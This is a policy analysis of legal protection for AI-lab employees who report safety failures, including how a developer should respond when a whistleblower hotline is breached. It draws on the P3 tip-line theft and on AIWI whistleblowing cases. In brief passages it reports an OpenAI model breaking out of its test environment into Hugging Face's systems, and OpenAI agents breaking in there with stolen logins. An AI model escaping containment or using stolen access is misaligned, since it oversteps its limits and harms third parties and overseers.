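Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a testing team very likely qualifies, though LawAI notes that the definition could include anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. Employees outside the definition can rely on an older California statute, section 1102.5, which protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53.

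Neither statute protects contractors, who do much of the industry's testing. An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered them, but according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, amendments removed that coverage and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

#### What a covered reporter can claim

SB 53 uses the American rule on the burden of proof, so a dismissed engineer only has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The engineer can also ask for a court order before trial, and the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. In deciding, the court considers whether the dismissal would discourage other employees from reporting. An appeal doesn't suspend the order, and an engineer who wins can recover legal fees.

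These are strong remedies for someone who can afford to start a case. The state's own penalty for retaliation is much weaker. It is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in within eleven minutes.

#### What SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 doesn't define a "reasonable" process, and it sets no rules on encryption, access logs or how long the company keeps a report. LawAI notes that companies are "not explicitly barred from seeking out the identity" of internal whistleblowers.

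Limiting the channel to covered employees would make a reporter easier to identify. If 300 of a company's 3,000 staff are covered, knowing that the reporter is one of them narrows the search tenfold, as much as the answers to about 3.3 yes-or-no questions would (log₂ 10). Opening the channel to everyone would avoid this and have few drawbacks.

The standard for protection is also stricter than the standard for using the channel. An employee may use the anonymous process if they believe in good faith that something is wrong, but they have a retaliation claim under section 1107.1 only if they had "reasonable cause" to believe it. Suppose a colleague of the engineer sees an empty folder and reports a skipped test, having missed a message saying that the results had moved. The colleague used the channel properly, but if a thief later posts the report and the manager punishes the colleague for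 it, the retaliation claim could depend on whether a reasonable person would have read that message first.

The engineer could instead go to the state's Attorney General, who runs a whistleblower hotline. LawAI criticises the lack of any confidentiality requirement for reports to the state. This seems slightly too harsh for the hotline, because section 1102.7 of the Labor Code requires officials to keep a caller's identity confidential, though only during the initial review of the call.

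### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act's main effect on whistleblowers is probably indirect, because it gives companies new duties and employees can report violations.

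The state's older labour law matters more to the engineer. It covers contractors, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even where no law forbids the conduct. LawAI notes that a danger to a single person can qualify, which is far below SB 53's threshold. To be protected when reporting to a public body, an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer first. This requirement pushes people towards the internal channel, for which the law sets no security standard.

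Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor who checked every promised test would find the empty folder even if nobody reported it. Illinois's general whistleblower law, like New York's, covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so it may protect the engineer from retaliation without a rule written for AI.

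### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is the only one of these laws with a real rule on channel security. Article 9 requires the channel to be designed and run in a way that protects the identity of the reporter and anyone mentioned in the report, and keeps out unauthorised staff. Each country's national law applies this duty to private employers with at least 50 workers, and the same safeguards apply to a vendor that runs the channel for them.

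Article 16 adds a duty of confidentiality. Without the reporter's explicit consent, nobody may disclose their identity to anyone except the staff authorised to handle the report, unless the law requires it for an investigation or court case. The duty also covers any information from which someone could deduce who the reporter is, such as the fact that they opened the results folder on Tuesday. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy follows this wording closely.

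The directive requires employers to keep reports no longer than is necessary and proportionate, but it doesn't prescribe encryption or a retention period. Regulators supply the detail, as Italy's did when it fined Bologna Airport.

The directive is weaker than SB 53 on anonymity because it lets each member state decide whether employers must accept anonymous reports. But Article 6 protects a person who reports anonymously, is later identified and suffers retaliation, as could happen to the engineer after a theft.

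The reporter also has a lighter burden of proof than in California. Once the engineer shows that they made a protected report and suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation unless whoever caused the harm proves they had duly justified grounds.

#### Reports about breaches of the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the directive has also covered reports of infringements of the EU's AI Act. The act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. It doesn't prescribe the engineer's particular test, so skipping that test wouldn't automatically be an infringement. But the engineer needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach, and a pattern of unfinished tests marked as done would help establish those grounds.

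The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened its own online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts reports in any official EU language, encrypts them, and lets reporters answer follow-up questions without giving their names. The report stays out of the systems of the employer and its vendor, at least until the office contacts the company, but a work laptop can still record the visit.

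The directive would protect an engineer employed in Paris who reports to the AI Office. An engineer in San Francisco could presumably use the same form, but SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, not to a European regulator. That engineer should talk to a lawyer before relying on the tool, and may want to report to the Attorney General as well.

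### Listed companies and Sarbanes-Oxley

Anthropic took on further duties when it went public in November 2026. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a listed company's board to set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing. These procedures must let employees submit concerns confidentially and anonymously.

A skipped cyberattack test isn't an accounting matter, so this duty doesn't cover it. But Anthropic could open the same channel to safety concerns without building a new system. That would help fill the gap the Future of Life Institute found in Anthropic's arrangements for complaints about senior executives.

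Section 806 of the act, which protects employees against retaliation, is broader than the act's rule on channels. It covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud, certain other kinds of fraud, or a violation of the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Suppose the company told investors in an official filing that it tests every model for cyberattack abilities before release. An engineer who knows this is untrue could argue that the filing misled shareholders. The argument would be much weaker if the company had said only that it "aims" to run such tests.

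The engineer would have 180 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor. The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53, and an employee who wins can get reinstatement, back pay and compensation.

Section 806 can also protect people whom SB 53 leaves out, but its reach has depended on who counts as an employee. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow readings by the Department of Labor led to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2014 that the section covers employees of contractors. Someone at a testing firm that Anthropic hires might therefore have a federal claim but not one under SB 53, provided the report is about misleading investors.

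Sarbanes-Oxley requires the audit committee to have procedures for receiving and retaining complaints, but it sets no technical standard for protecting them.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who report dangers from AI. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

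The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or a member of Congress. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. An employee could bring a claim within six years of the retaliation, or within three years of discovering the relevant facts if that is later, up to a limit of ten years.

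The longer deadline would help people who learn why they lost a promotion only from a later leak. Under the 180-day deadline in Sarbanes-Oxley, they could easily be too late.

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to remove the words about failing to respond appropriately. As drafted, the bill would require the engineer to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could defend itself by citing almost any response, such as a meeting about the empty folder.

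They also propose naming equity among the remedies, because courts haven't settled how to treat shares an employee has not yet earned. AI developers pay staff so much in equity that recovering it could be worth more to a dismissed engineer than double salary.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) lists no Senate action after the bill's introduction on 15 May 2025. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

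That route has been slow too. A Senate vote to begin debate on the defence bill failed 50–46 on 14 July, according to MeriTalk. In early October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) described the two chambers as still reconciling their versions. The amendment will help reporters only if it is in the final text. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

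#### The Great American AI Act and its successor

A third proposal lost its whistleblower protections before it became a bill. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a draft for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft combined whistleblower protections with a three-year limit on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

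On 23 July, the two introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. According to the Canary Institute's post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the bill contains "not one word" of the whistleblower protections. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

The omission is frustrating for the engineer, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk suits their case better than California's. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers a model's help in developing a cyber weapon, so the danger could count even if a human directs the attack. According to the Canary Institute's post, members of the public could also submit incident reports to the Commerce Department in confidence. An employee could presumably do the same, but would have no new protection if the employer found out.

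The FRONTIER Act could also weaken state protection. Its sponsors say it would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 on transparency, audits and incident reporting. If SB 53's framework duty disappeared, the engineer could no longer report a breach of it, but could report a breach of the new federal duty instead. Section 1102.5 should protect that report because it covers federal as well as state violations. But the Canary Institute warns that a court could strike down the federal duties and leave the override in place. The engineer might then have no violation to report.

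#### The White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether they will cover reporting channels. The accord is voluntary, so an employee who reports a breach of it is not necessarily reporting a breach of the law.

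### Trade secrets and the right to speak

AI companies have legitimate reasons to restrict what employees may disclose. Bullock and Arnold, who support the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, accept that a law that is too broad could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors without penalty. A report about a dangerous model may also explain how to misuse it. Bullock and Arnold consider the bill sensible partly because it protects disclosures inside the company and to appropriate officials, but not to the media or watchdog groups.

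The bill also imposes "no affirmative obligations" on companies, as Bullock and Arnold put it, since a company complies by not retaliating. This makes the bill easier to pass, but it also means the bill would do nothing about a badly secured hotline.

Gitau and colleagues want to extend protection to public disclosures made when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They would also protect outside evaluators who test a model under a written agreement but are not the developer's employees or contractors. They would forbid companies to impede or discourage protected reports, a ban modelled on an SEC rule that stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting the SEC.

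The companies have a strong case against unlimited disclosure to the press, but a weak one against reports to a regulator, who can keep a trade secret. Protecting an outside evaluator who goes to the government also seems unlikely to help a competitor. The EU already allows public disclosure under conditions close to those that Gitau and colleagues propose. It also protects whistleblowers who reveal a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to think this was necessary to expose the breach. Similar rules seem reasonable for the United States, although it would be hard to judge whether a danger from an untested model is "imminent".

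### When a theft reveals the reporter

If the engineer reports confidentially and a thief then copies the vendor's database and posts the engineer's name online, nobody at the company has broken a promise.

| Law | Is the skipped test covered? | Must the employer protect the name? | Security standard for the channel | Effect of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably, if the test is in the published framework | It must offer anonymity, but may look for the reporter | An undefined "reasonable" process | A claim only if the employer retaliates |
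| New York labour law | Yes, if the engineer reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific | No | None | A claim only if the employer retaliates |
| EU directive | Yes, with reasonable grounds to believe the company broke the AI Act | Yes, including clues to it | Secure design and operation, without technical details | Possible penalties for poor security, and a claim if the employer retaliates |
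| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if the engineer reasonably believes the company misled investors or broke SEC rules | Only for complaints about accounting and auditing | None | A claim only if the employer retaliates |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Probably, if the company failed to respond appropriately | No | None | A claim only if the employer retaliates |

The American whistleblower laws give the engineer no claim for the exposure itself. Privacy and data-security laws may give one, but the engineer would be in the same legal position as any customer whose details leaked, even though the harm could be much worse.

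If the manager does retaliate, the theft may make the case easier to prove. Once the name is online, the employer can less easily claim not to have known who the reporter was, especially if company logs show that the manager downloaded the file on Monday and removed the engineer from the project on Friday.

Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation whenever an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a protected report. This would help an engineer dismissed three weeks after reporting, but not one whose name a thief exposed a year later, because the 90 days would have run out before the manager knew whom to punish. Counting from the day the employer learned the reporter's identity would fix this, though that day may be hard to prove.

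The law can also fail to protect a colleague whom the manager wrongly suspects. Section 1107.1 forbids retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" information, and this colleague disclosed nothing. California's older section 1102.5 does cover retaliation by an employer who believes that the employee made a report, but only if the report was about a violation of the law. This is another reason for the engineer to cite the framework.

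A company can close these gaps without waiting for legislators. OpenAI could extend the confidentiality promise in its EU appendix to American staff. Any developer could also add the security measures that SB 53 leaves out to its contract with the hotline vendor, and publish those clauses so employees can read them before they report.

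## Responding when reporters' data has been exposed

A contract can require a hotline vendor to warn an AI developer quickly when data is stolen, but the developer still has to decide how to respond. Navigate360, the American company that owns P3, had to respond when P3's crime tips were stolen. Its clients had promised the tipsters anonymity, so they were in much the same position as an AI developer whose vendor has been breached.

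### What Navigate360 told its clients

The fullest account comes from Toronto Crime Stoppers (2026), a charity that had used P3 since 2018 and published a dated timeline on 21 October.

| Date in 2026 | What Navigate360 told Toronto Crime Stoppers |
|---|---|
| 18–19 March | It had not confirmed an incident, and P3 was fully operational |
| 25 March | Someone had got in with a customer's stolen login, but the system was safe |
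| 9 April | The thief had taken data from some Canadian programmes, but not Toronto's |
| 28 May | The thief had taken about 91 gigabytes, since "recovered", and programmes could ask whether it included their data |
| 9 June | It did include Toronto's data |
| 6 July | The thief had taken 176,859 Toronto tips, of which 12,392 "potentially" contained personal information |
| September–October | The company had a list of about 14,973 names from the tips, but did not say whose they were |

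The charity has an obvious interest in blaming its vendor, but other clients' accounts are consistent with its own. CP24's *crime stoppers cyber breach may put tipsters lives at risk* (2026) reports that Vancouver police heard of the breach in May but got no specifics. The Waterloo Regional Police Service's *Waterloo Regional Police Monitoring Cybersecurity Incident Involving Crime Stoppers Service Provider* (2026) shows that the Crime Stoppers programme in Waterloo, Ontario, was still asking Navigate360 in July how extensive the damage was.

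Navigate360 (2026) said in a public notice on 23 October that an intruder had copied data between 21 November 2025 and 5 March 2026. The company had noticed suspicious activity around 18 March, about when journalists reported the theft and some 219 days before the notice. The notice doesn't name P3 or mention tips. It says there is no evidence of fraud or identity theft, but a tipster has more to fear from the person they accused than from fraud. It also asks callers to have "this letter" ready, but people whose addresses the company never had would not have been sent one.

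Two US senators, Margaret Hassan and Jim Banks, had pressed the company much earlier. In a letter dated 24 April (Office of Senator Hassan, 2026), they asked seven questions and requested answers by 8 May. Four were about the breach: how the hacker got in, what personal information the hacker stole, how many people it concerned, and what help affected schools would get. The senators also asked whether tips were fully anonymous, how many employees could see personal information, and whether the company had ever shared any with law enforcement or because of a court order. An AI developer could ask its hotline vendor those last three questions without waiting for a breach, because they concern ordinary access.

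### Acting before anyone confirms the theft

The company should assume that the breach affects reporters until someone shows that it doesn't. Toronto Crime Stoppers stopped using P3 for a few days in April, then resumed. It had heard that its data was safe, so for two months it had no reason to warn anybody.

In March, Langreo and Prothero (2026), in *A Potential Breach of an Anonymous Tip App Could Have Exposed Sensitive*, quoted Navigate360's chief executive as saying "we have not confirmed that any sensitive information has been accessed or misused". Doug Levin, a school cybersecurity expert interviewed for the article, advised schools to suspend the platform anyway and demand updates. Portland's police also asked the public to stop using it temporarily, according to Straight Arrow News' *Portland police urge residents to avoid Crime Stoppers following hack*. If they had been wrong, the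 result would have been a few weeks of inconvenience.

Disproving exposure requires complete logs for the whole period, showing that nobody improperly opened the case database. A vendor that keeps logs for only 90 days can't provide them for a longer intrusion. On 18 March, such logs would have reached back only to 18 December, missing almost four weeks in which the intruder was copying P3's data.

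#### Choosing who responds

A manager who is accused in a report and joins the breach response team gets a legitimate reason to open the reports. Excluding accused managers is difficult because nobody can tell who they are without reading the reports. A non-executive director could appoint an outside lawyer to check the stolen reports and pick the team. The lawyer should choose from a long list of candidates, because a person struck off a short list would realize that somebody had complained about them.

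#### Preserving evidence

Investigators mostly need server logs, file names and file sizes to learn how the intruder got in and what they copied. The vendor can make one encrypted copy of the affected server and give the key only to the outside lawyer. The vendor should also record the copy's hash, a short code computed from the data that will no longer match if anyone alters the copy.

Navigate360 hired a data mining firm to review the stolen files in detail, and that firm presumably needed a readable copy. Toronto Crime Stoppers, a Navigate360 client, has repeatedly asked through its lawyers for the text of its stolen tips. It needs to read the tips to judge the danger to tipsters, but sending the text would put a copy on another set of computers. Navigate360 could instead let two people from Toronto Crime Stoppers read the tips on a locked-down machine that doesn't allow downloads.

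Someone does have to read the exposed reports, because a search for names and phone numbers would miss a clue like the engineer's empty results folder. Navigate360 found potential personal information in 7% of the Toronto tips. Journalists at Canada's CBC found it in about half of the 1.5 million leaked Canadian tips they studied, according to *Toronto crime tips org freezes operations after details of data breach come* (Smalley, 2026). The two counts cover different tips and may use different definitions. The CBC journalists also reached more than a dozen tipsters while the programmes that had promised them anonymity still didn't know what the files contained.

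#### Closing the mailbox

If the thief may have reporters' access codes, the vendor should disable the mailbox so nobody can read new messages or pose as a reporter. In March, Toronto Crime Stoppers reset its own passwords and turned on a second login check. These steps were sensible but wouldn't have stopped someone who had a tipster's code.

The company needs a replacement channel the same day, because the engineer's release may be only days away. In October, Toronto Crime Stoppers shut down completely and told the national call centre to refuse its calls too. By November, Crime Stoppers programmes were being advised to take tips by phone only (Murray, 2026, *Crime Stoppers chapters advised to use phone-only tips after P3 breach*). Phone tips are safer only if the operator doesn't type them into the breached database. For an AI developer, an outside law firm that takes calls and keeps its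 own notes would do as a stopgap.

#### Banning searches of the stolen files

Before announcing anything, the company should forbid staff from downloading, opening or sharing the stolen files, or giving them to an AI tool. It should also block the files from its internal search index and from AI agents that can browse the web. Only the outside lawyer's team should be allowed to open them.

The company can't stop managers from reading the stolen files at home, but it can make doing so a disciplinary offence. A manager who repeats a detail from a stolen report has then given evidence of the offence. Reporters are among the people most likely to look for the files, so records of blocked downloads could help identify them. Those records should go only to the outside lawyer, who can also check the files for anyone worried about being in them.

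### Warning an anonymous reporter

A company can telephone a reporter who gave a name, but the mailbox may be its only way to contact an anonymous one, and the thief may be watching that mailbox. The P3 theft affected Nevada's school tip line, SafeVoice, which used Navigate360's software. EconoTimes' *Nevada Says Navigate360 Breach Hit About 10% of SafeVoice Tips With Personal* (2026) reported that the tip line's anonymous design limited the state's ability to contact users.

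Nevada chose to post a general notice on its Department of Education's *SafeVoice Nevada* page, saying that the breach had compromised about 10% of the tips with personal information from November 2025 to March 2026 and giving a call centre's number. The department left the sentence "Tips always stay anonymous" further down the page.

| Way of warning | Who gets the warning | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
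| Message in the mailbox | Reporters who still log in | A thief with the code reads it, or network logs show the visit |
| Notice to all staff | Everyone now at the company | The accused manager learns that there are files to look for |
| Public notice | Former staff as well | Outsiders learn this too |
| Private approach to the likeliest author | Perhaps the right person | The company has to work out who reported, and may be wrong |
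| Message through outside lawyers or support groups | Reporters who have already contacted them | Everyone else hears nothing |

Privately approaching the suspected reporter is the worst response, though it is the one a kind-hearted HR officer will find most tempting. An officer who relied on comparing writing styles could easily approach the wrong person, and would then reveal to an uninvolved colleague that someone on the team had made a report. Even if the officer guesses correctly, the meeting leaves a calendar entry, and a second person now knows who made the report.

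The mailbox alone would miss many people, because at the median organisation in NAVEX's benchmark, most anonymous reporters never returned to the system.

That leaves the general notice, even though it could also alert the manager. If the files are already online, the manager will probably hear about them from the news. If they aren't, announcing the theft creates some danger, and a company can reasonably wait a day or two until the search ban and the lawyer's phone line are in place. It can't justify waiting for months, because the thief may publish the files before the engineer knows they were stolen.

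The company should email the same notice to all staff, post it publicly, and show it in place of the mailbox's login page. The email should contain the full notice, so that nobody has to click a link and leave a trace. The notice should name the affected system and give the dates and kinds of data at risk, but not the number of reports or the departments they came from. It should also warn that a thief could pose as an investigator and write to a reporter. Toronto Crime Stoppers gave tipsters a good warning of this kind: "We will never contact you first to ask for your tip number".

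A company can make all this easier before any breach. When the engineer submits a report, the form could give the address of a public web page where the company will post any warning. The engineer could check it from home every few weeks without logging in.

### What notification law requires

#### The European Union

The GDPR requires an employer to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The hotline vendor must tell the employer about a breach without undue delay. An employer that doesn't yet have all the details must still notify the authority on time, and can supply the rest in stages. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version applies.

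If the risk to people is high, the employer must also tell them without undue delay, though the law sets no deadline in hours. The employer does not have to tell them if encryption has made the data unreadable to the thief. This exception is reasonable while the encryption holds, but it gives reporters no warning that a thief could keep the files until the encryption fails.

The law very likely covers the engineer's anonymous report. Personal data includes information about anyone the holder could identify indirectly, and the employer's access logs would narrow the author down to a few people. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether each could realistically identify the person. A vendor without those logs might therefore argue that the report isn't personal data in its hands, but the employer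 could hardly make that argument.

The employer doesn't have to find out who the engineer is to send a warning. The GDPR doesn't require a company to identify people just to comply with it, and it allows a public announcement where notifying each person would take disproportionate effort.

#### US states

Every US state has a breach notification law, but these laws generally apply only to listed kinds of data. California's list covers a person's name combined with data such as a Social Security number, a bank account number with its access code, or medical information. It doesn't cover a name attached to a complaint about a skipped safety test. The law may therefore not require a lab to warn even a reporter whose name is in the stolen file, let alone one whose identity can only be inferred from it.

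The list also includes a username or email address combined with a password that opens an online account. A lawyer could argue that a hotline's case number and PIN are equivalent, but the statute wasn't written with hotlines in mind.

Where California's law applies, a vendor must tell the employer immediately after discovering the breach. Since January 2026, the employer has had 30 days to notify the people affected, with some room for delay if the police request it or the company is still establishing the breach's scope. If it notifies more than 500 Californians, it has another 15 days to tell the Attorney General. A company without enough contact details can post a notice on its website and in statewide media. New York also allows 30 days and Texas allows 60, and their laws cover similar types of data.

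An AI developer should apply the European rule to all its staff. An engineer in San Francisco has as much to lose from a breach as one in Paris, and sending everyone the same notice is simpler than preparing two.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into the P3 breach in late October, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner opens investigation into Crime Stoppers data breach* (2026). A week later, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC (2026) began its own and said that, because the information was so sensitive, people who thought the breach had affected them did not need to complain. Companies should likewise protect reporters without requiring them to come forward, because someone trying to stay anonymous can't request protection by name.

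### Protecting people afterwards

Notifying the engineer of the danger doesn't reduce it. Over the following months, the company also has to make it harder to retaliate against named reporters and anyone else whom a reader of the stolen files might suspect.

The first task is to record each likely reporter's position, including their job, pay, performance ratings, project access and unvested equity, as it stood the day before the intruder first got in, not the day the company found out. Without this record, a manager can later claim that a decline began earlier. In P3's case those dates were almost four months apart, and a manager with early access to the files could have done a lot of damage in between.

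A list of likely reporters would be more dangerous than the stolen database, because a thief who has the database still has to work out who wrote the anonymous reports, and the list would supply the company's best guesses. The company can avoid making such a list by saving the same details for everyone in each affected department. Even the choice of departments is revealing, so in a company of 3,000 it may be easier to save the records of all staff. An outside firm should hold the encrypted file, and nobody should open an employee's entry unless that employee asks for help or faces dismissal or demotion.

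Next, someone outside the company should review those dismissals and demotions before they take effect. The review has to cover whole departments, because if it covered only reporters, a delayed dismissal would reveal that the person was one. The workload is modest. In a department of 150 people where 3% lose their jobs each year, the reviewer would see four or five dismissals a year, plus some demotions. The review also protects the engineer's eleven teammates, any of whom the manager might wrongly blame.

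People who think they are at risk also need a lawyer who doesn't work for the company. The company can pay a law firm in advance and receive bills that show only the total hours. Ten hours for each member of a team of twelve, at $800 an hour, would cost $96,000, a small sum for a company that pays its staff millions in stock. The arrangement should forbid the firm to tell the company who called, and should let people choose another lawyer if they distrust the company's choice.

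The watch needs an end date, or the saved records will become another permanent archive to steal. Two years would cover two rounds of pay and promotion decisions at most companies, though no study supports that figure over any other. The outside firm could extend the watch if the files reappeared online or a reporter's name became public. When the watch ends, the firm should offer people their own records, keep whatever an open dispute requires, and delete the rest.

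### A timeline from the first hour to closure

The sequence below combines the legal deadlines with the lessons of the P3 case, and the last column shows which steps have another basis. No regulator or standard sets out the whole sequence.

| Time since first suspicion | What the company does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Assumes the breach affects reporters, saves the logs, disables the mailbox and calls a non-executive director | Levin advised suspending the platform; the rest is synthesis |
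| First day | Appoints the outside lawyer, who picks a team without accused managers; bans searches of the files; opens a replacement channel | Synthesis |
| Three days | Notifies the European regulator, then sends one notice to all staff and the public, with an independent lawyer's number | The GDPR's 72 hours, which start when the company becomes aware; a single notice for everyone is synthesis |
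| One month | Sends any notices that state law requires; finishes reading the stolen reports for clues; saves staff records and starts the outside review | 30 days in California and New York; the rest is synthesis |
| One year | Publishes an update, and has the outside firm check for unusual departures and for new copies of the files | Synthesis |
| Two years | Ends the watch, deletes the saved records and tells staff that it has done so | Synthesis |

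The order of the steps matters more than the exact hours, especially that the search ban comes before the notice. A company may not be able to choose the order if it first hears of the theft from a journalist, as many of P3's clients probably did. It would then have to take the first three days' steps in an afternoon, which it can do only if it has already retained the lawyer and drafted the notice.

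## Judging the effect on safety disclosures

Handling a breach well protects people who have already reported, but it may do less for the engineer's colleagues, who saw the breach happen and have to decide whether to report the next skipped test. After a breach or a publicised dismissal, they might keep quiet, leave out details, talk to a journalist instead of the company, or go to a regulator sooner.

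Research in other workplaces suggests that fear discourages people from reporting problems. The Bangladeshi clothing workers reported far more harassment once they could deny having complained, and American workers made more safety complaints when losing a job would cost them less. Neither study covered what happens after a leak or a publicised dismissal. For AI developers, the direct evidence is mostly cases that became public and accounts from people who lost their jobs.

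### Cases collected by the AI Whistleblower Initiative

AIWI looked for every known whistleblowing case at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. By March 2026 it had published 22 of them, choosing cases that concerned AI safety or the frontier AI companies. Six of the 22 involve named people.

| Named case | Company | Concern | First report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson | Google | AI tools for authoritarian surveillance | Internal |
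| Timnit Gebru | Google | Suppression of knowledge about the risks of language models | Internal |
| Lukasz Krupski | Tesla | Safety of the Autopilot driving feature | Internal |
| Frances Haugen | Facebook, now Meta | Algorithms that amplify harmful content | External |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Suppression of knowledge about AI risks | External |
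| Shane Jones | Microsoft | Violent and harmful pictures from an image generator | Internal |

AIWI concludes that people usually take concerns outside the company after internal channels fail them. That may be right, but a search for public cases can't find reports that managers dealt with properly, because nobody outside the company would have heard of them. AIWI's finding that all six cases had some impact on the company has the same problem, since a disclosure that changed nothing would probably have attracted less coverage and might never have been included.

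The personal outcomes were mixed. Jones still works at Microsoft, Krupski has won two legal cases, and AIWI notes that many of the others founded nonprofits or kept working in the field. An employee who reads only about dismissals may therefore overestimate the danger, but people whose careers never recovered may be less willing to take part in a published case study.

The other 16 cases are anonymous and come from AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, which tracked 30 selected cases between March 2025 and February 2026 and classed 16 as related to AI safety. Seven of the 16 concern OpenAI, six xAI, two Meta and one Anthropic, though AIWI's overview page gives six for OpenAI and five for xAI. In most cases the insiders went to the press, and their number ranged from one to more than 30. AIWI relied on public information and did not ask the companies for their side.

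Perhaps half of the 16 are safety-relevant disclosures by people who worked at an AI company. The sources for the Anthropic case included senior Pentagon officials, and a former Pentagon contracting official was a source for one of the xAI stories. Another case concerns slow progress on OpenAI's data centres. In the case about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofit critics, several of the main sources gave their names, including Joshua Achiam, who criticised the company while still working there.

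One of the remaining cases closely resembles the engineer's. In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days. Testers also said that OpenAI had run some tests on earlier versions of a model rather than the released version. AIWI reports that METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, corroborated the account. Eight sources could give specific, checkable details without any one of them standing out, an advantage the engineer doesn't have when filling in a form alone.

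#### Why the cases can't measure silence

AIWI says that anonymous reporting has become far more common, citing one year in which anonymous cases outnumbered the named cases it had documented over almost a decade. The comparison is shaky because AIWI selected both sets by hand and reporters now pay much more attention to AI companies than they did in 2018. AIWI also counted cases rather than people, so the "Right to Warn" letter is one named case although seven people signed it by name, and a story based on accounts from more than 30 xAI workers is one anonymous case.

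Even a perfect count of public cases would not show how many people kept quiet. Suppose 100 people at each of two companies notice a safety problem, and five at each company talk to the press. Both companies then have five public disclosures, but at the first the other 95 people report internally and get the problem fixed, while at the second they say nothing.

A change over time is just as hard to interpret. If leaks double after a breach, the extra sources may be people who would otherwise have used the internal channel, which would be bad for the company, or people who would otherwise have said nothing.

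### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The clearest recent test of how AI staff respond to a publicised dismissal began with a security incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face that its AI agents had carried out with stolen logins. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

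Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Korbak and Balesni also worked on monitorability, which is how well people can follow a model's written reasoning and notice harmful plans in it. The subheading of Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

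On 1 September, The Information published an article about concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model was harder to monitor. OpenAI's security team was presumably looking for the source of this article when it asked the three researchers to unlock their phones. Free Press Journal reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert over Signal, which they deny.

The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later they published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. The table combines the letter with their individual social media posts.

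| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing | His messages to METR, the policy in force on each date, and any approval from his managers |
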